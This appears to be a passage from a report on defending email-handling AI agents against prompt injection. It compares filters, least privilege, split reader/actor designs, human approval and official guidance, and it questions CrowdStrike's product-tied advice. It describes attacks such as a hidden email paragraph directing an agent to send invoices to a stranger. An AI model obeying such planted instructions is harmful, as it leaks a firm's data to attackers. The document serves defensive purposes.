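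Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks is impressive, but the result may not carry over to an agent that sends email. A program that knows a password can check whether an answer contains it. Detecting that an ordinary invoice is going to the wrong person is much harder, because nothing in the invoice itself is wrong.

Filters are still worth having because they stop careless attackers and make others try more times, which gives the defender a chance to notice. David C recommends recording what the model reads and writes and which tools it calls, since a run of failed calls could mean an attacker is refining an injection.

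An AI email filter that gets confused or runs out of time should hold the message for a person to check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise say that agents in general should stop and ask a human when a situation is uncertain.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

If an agent will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, the safest approach is to limit what the attacker could gain through it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of the most serious software security risks, advises developers to give agents fewer tools, fewer functions in each tool and fewer permissions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP also has a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, limited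 task.

David C passes on a stricter rule from a discussion on X. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the building firm has no right to open its invoices, so an agent reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to open them either.

The rule is easy to understand and would have blocked the hidden paragraph in the building firm's email. But it also stops an agent from doing much of what people want it to do. For example, a supplier who asks about a late payment has no right to search the firm's accounts, yet the manager may want the agent to search them before it drafts a reply.

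Progent, the defense that held up in Ma and colleagues' test, is less strict. It uses a language model to write rules for which actions a task needs, and ordinary code enforces them. If the manager asks for a summary of the morning's email, the rules can block sending anything, so a hidden instruction to send invoices would fail even if the model follows it.

Progent's developers attacked their own system and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). The weak point is the model that writes the rules, because an attacker might be able to influence it too. Even the lowest of these rates would be worrying in an agent that reads hundreds of strangers' emails a day.

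The user's wording also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues compared requests that specify an action and all its details, requests that specify the action but let the agent find the details in a document, and requests that tell the agent to do whatever the document requires. Attacks succeeded far more often on the last kind. The office manager's request to deal with the routine messages is similar. When a request is that open, it is hard to write a rule that separates the attacker's instruction from the work she wanted done.

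### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

Another approach is to split the agent in two, so that the part that reads strangers' messages can't act on them. The shop's email agent could work like this:

1. One model reads the customer's email. It has no tools, and it can return only an order number and one of five request types, such as "where is my order".
2. Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the address the email came from.
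3. A second model, which never receives the email, looks up the order and writes the reply.

A hidden request for all of last month's orders might fool the first model, but no field could carry that request to the second. The attacker can at most change the order number or the request type, and the code between the two models limits the effect of either change.

The arrangement fails if the developers add a free-text field, for example to let the second model write a friendlier reply, because the first model could then copy the attacker's instruction into it. Without free text, the agent can only handle requests its developers anticipated. This suits a shop that gets the same few questions every day, but it would be a poor fit for the office manager, whose messages vary much more.

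The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a version of this design, with separate agents for different functions and strict controls on what passes between them. They suggest roles such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator", which takes actions. They give no test results for this or any of their other advice. Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses and found that some that constrain an agent's actions still protected it from an adaptive attacker. But many of the ten either made the agent much less useful or were insecure.

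### Asking a person first

Human approval can stop an injection just before the agent sends the invoices, but only if someone reads the request carefully. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to undo, such as deleting important records. They say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are. If the agent decided, an attacker could try to make it classify sending the invoices as routine.

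For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents. This is cheaper than human approval but offers less protection than it seems to, because the same injection may fool all of them. It would work better if the approving agents used different models and never read the suspicious email.

The approval screen should show the actual recipient and attachments, taken from the request the program is about to carry out. It shouldn't rely on a summary written by the model, because the attacker may have influenced the model. Even with such a screen, a person could have approved a normal-looking email in the postmark-mcp case, because the connector added the extra recipient after the agent had handed over the message.

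### What official bodies advise

OWASP's 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models, published in August, puts prompt injection first, as the previous editions did. For this edition, OWASP (2026) says it tested its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents. The experts ranked prompt injection far higher than its number of incidents would have, which alone would not have put it in the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

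OWASP says few successful injections reach public databases because companies work hard to prevent them. That may be right, but it may also be that attackers rarely try injections because poisoned packages and stolen keys are easier, or that victims don't notice them. The incident count can't show which explanation is correct, but it suggests that a company with limited time should fix its passwords and install patches before it buys an injection filter.

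Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving an AI system too much functionality, permission or autonomy, rose from sixth to third on OWASP's list. Unbounded consumption, which includes running up a victim's AI bill, rose from tenth to sixth. To defend against it, OWASP recommends limiting how many requests each user can make. A separate list for AI agents came out in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, companies and other contributors, according to OWASP (2025).

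The US standards agency NIST has less to offer so far. It released a preliminary draft of general guidance on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025, the National Law Review reported. It plans detailed sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. But NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page last updated in October 2026, has an outline only for predictive AI, and that outline doesn't cover agents. The project's name comes from a September executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

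In NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that responding companies and researchers broadly agree that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common requests included least privilege, narrowly limited credentials, rules enforced by ordinary code, and human oversight that increases with the risk.

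None of these bodies advises against using AI altogether. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organizations to keep adopting it for security work, while warning that agents with tools and broad access create openings for prompt injection. But the joint guidance from May is much more cautious than CrowdStrike's report. The agencies say organizations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access.

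### What CrowdStrike sells

CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in its advice. Eight pages about its products and services immediately follow its two pages of recommendations, and several recommendations closely match something it sells.

| CrowdStrike's advice | What it sells for this | Support from independent bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor employees' use of AI tools | Falcon AI Detection and Response (AIDR); an assessment that looks for unapproved AI | Partial: the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, and David C, stress monitoring AI systems more than employees |
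| Control access and limit non-human accounts | Falcon Next-Gen Identity Security | Strong: the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, and OWASP's list, recommend minimal permissions |
| Stop sensitive data from leaking | Falcon Data Protection | Partial: the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend data loss controls suited to agents |
| Protect in-house AI applications while they run | AIDR; AI Red Team Services, which test for weaknesses | Strong on the need, but David C warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection |
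| Check vendors, packages and dependencies | An assessment that looks for risky AI integrations | Strong: the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend trusted sources and approved versions |

The overlap doesn't make the advice wrong. The agencies behind the joint guidance agree with much of that advice, and they don't sell security software. OWASP is less independent, because security companies sponsor its AI project and the founder of its language model list works for one.

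CrowdStrike describes AIDR as providing real-time threat detection, access controls and automated response for prompts and agents. The description doesn't include a detection rate or a claim that the product stops every injection. Given Ma and colleagues' results, a buyer would want to know how well AIDR works against an attacker who keeps rewriting the prompt, and how often it blocks legitimate work.

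The clearest sign of a commercial slant in CrowdStrike's recommendations is that they don't mention spending limits, human approval of an agent's actions, or keeping agents away from sensitive work. Organizations can do much of this with settings they already have, or by deciding not to use an agent for a particular job. David C says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection may not be a good use for a language model.
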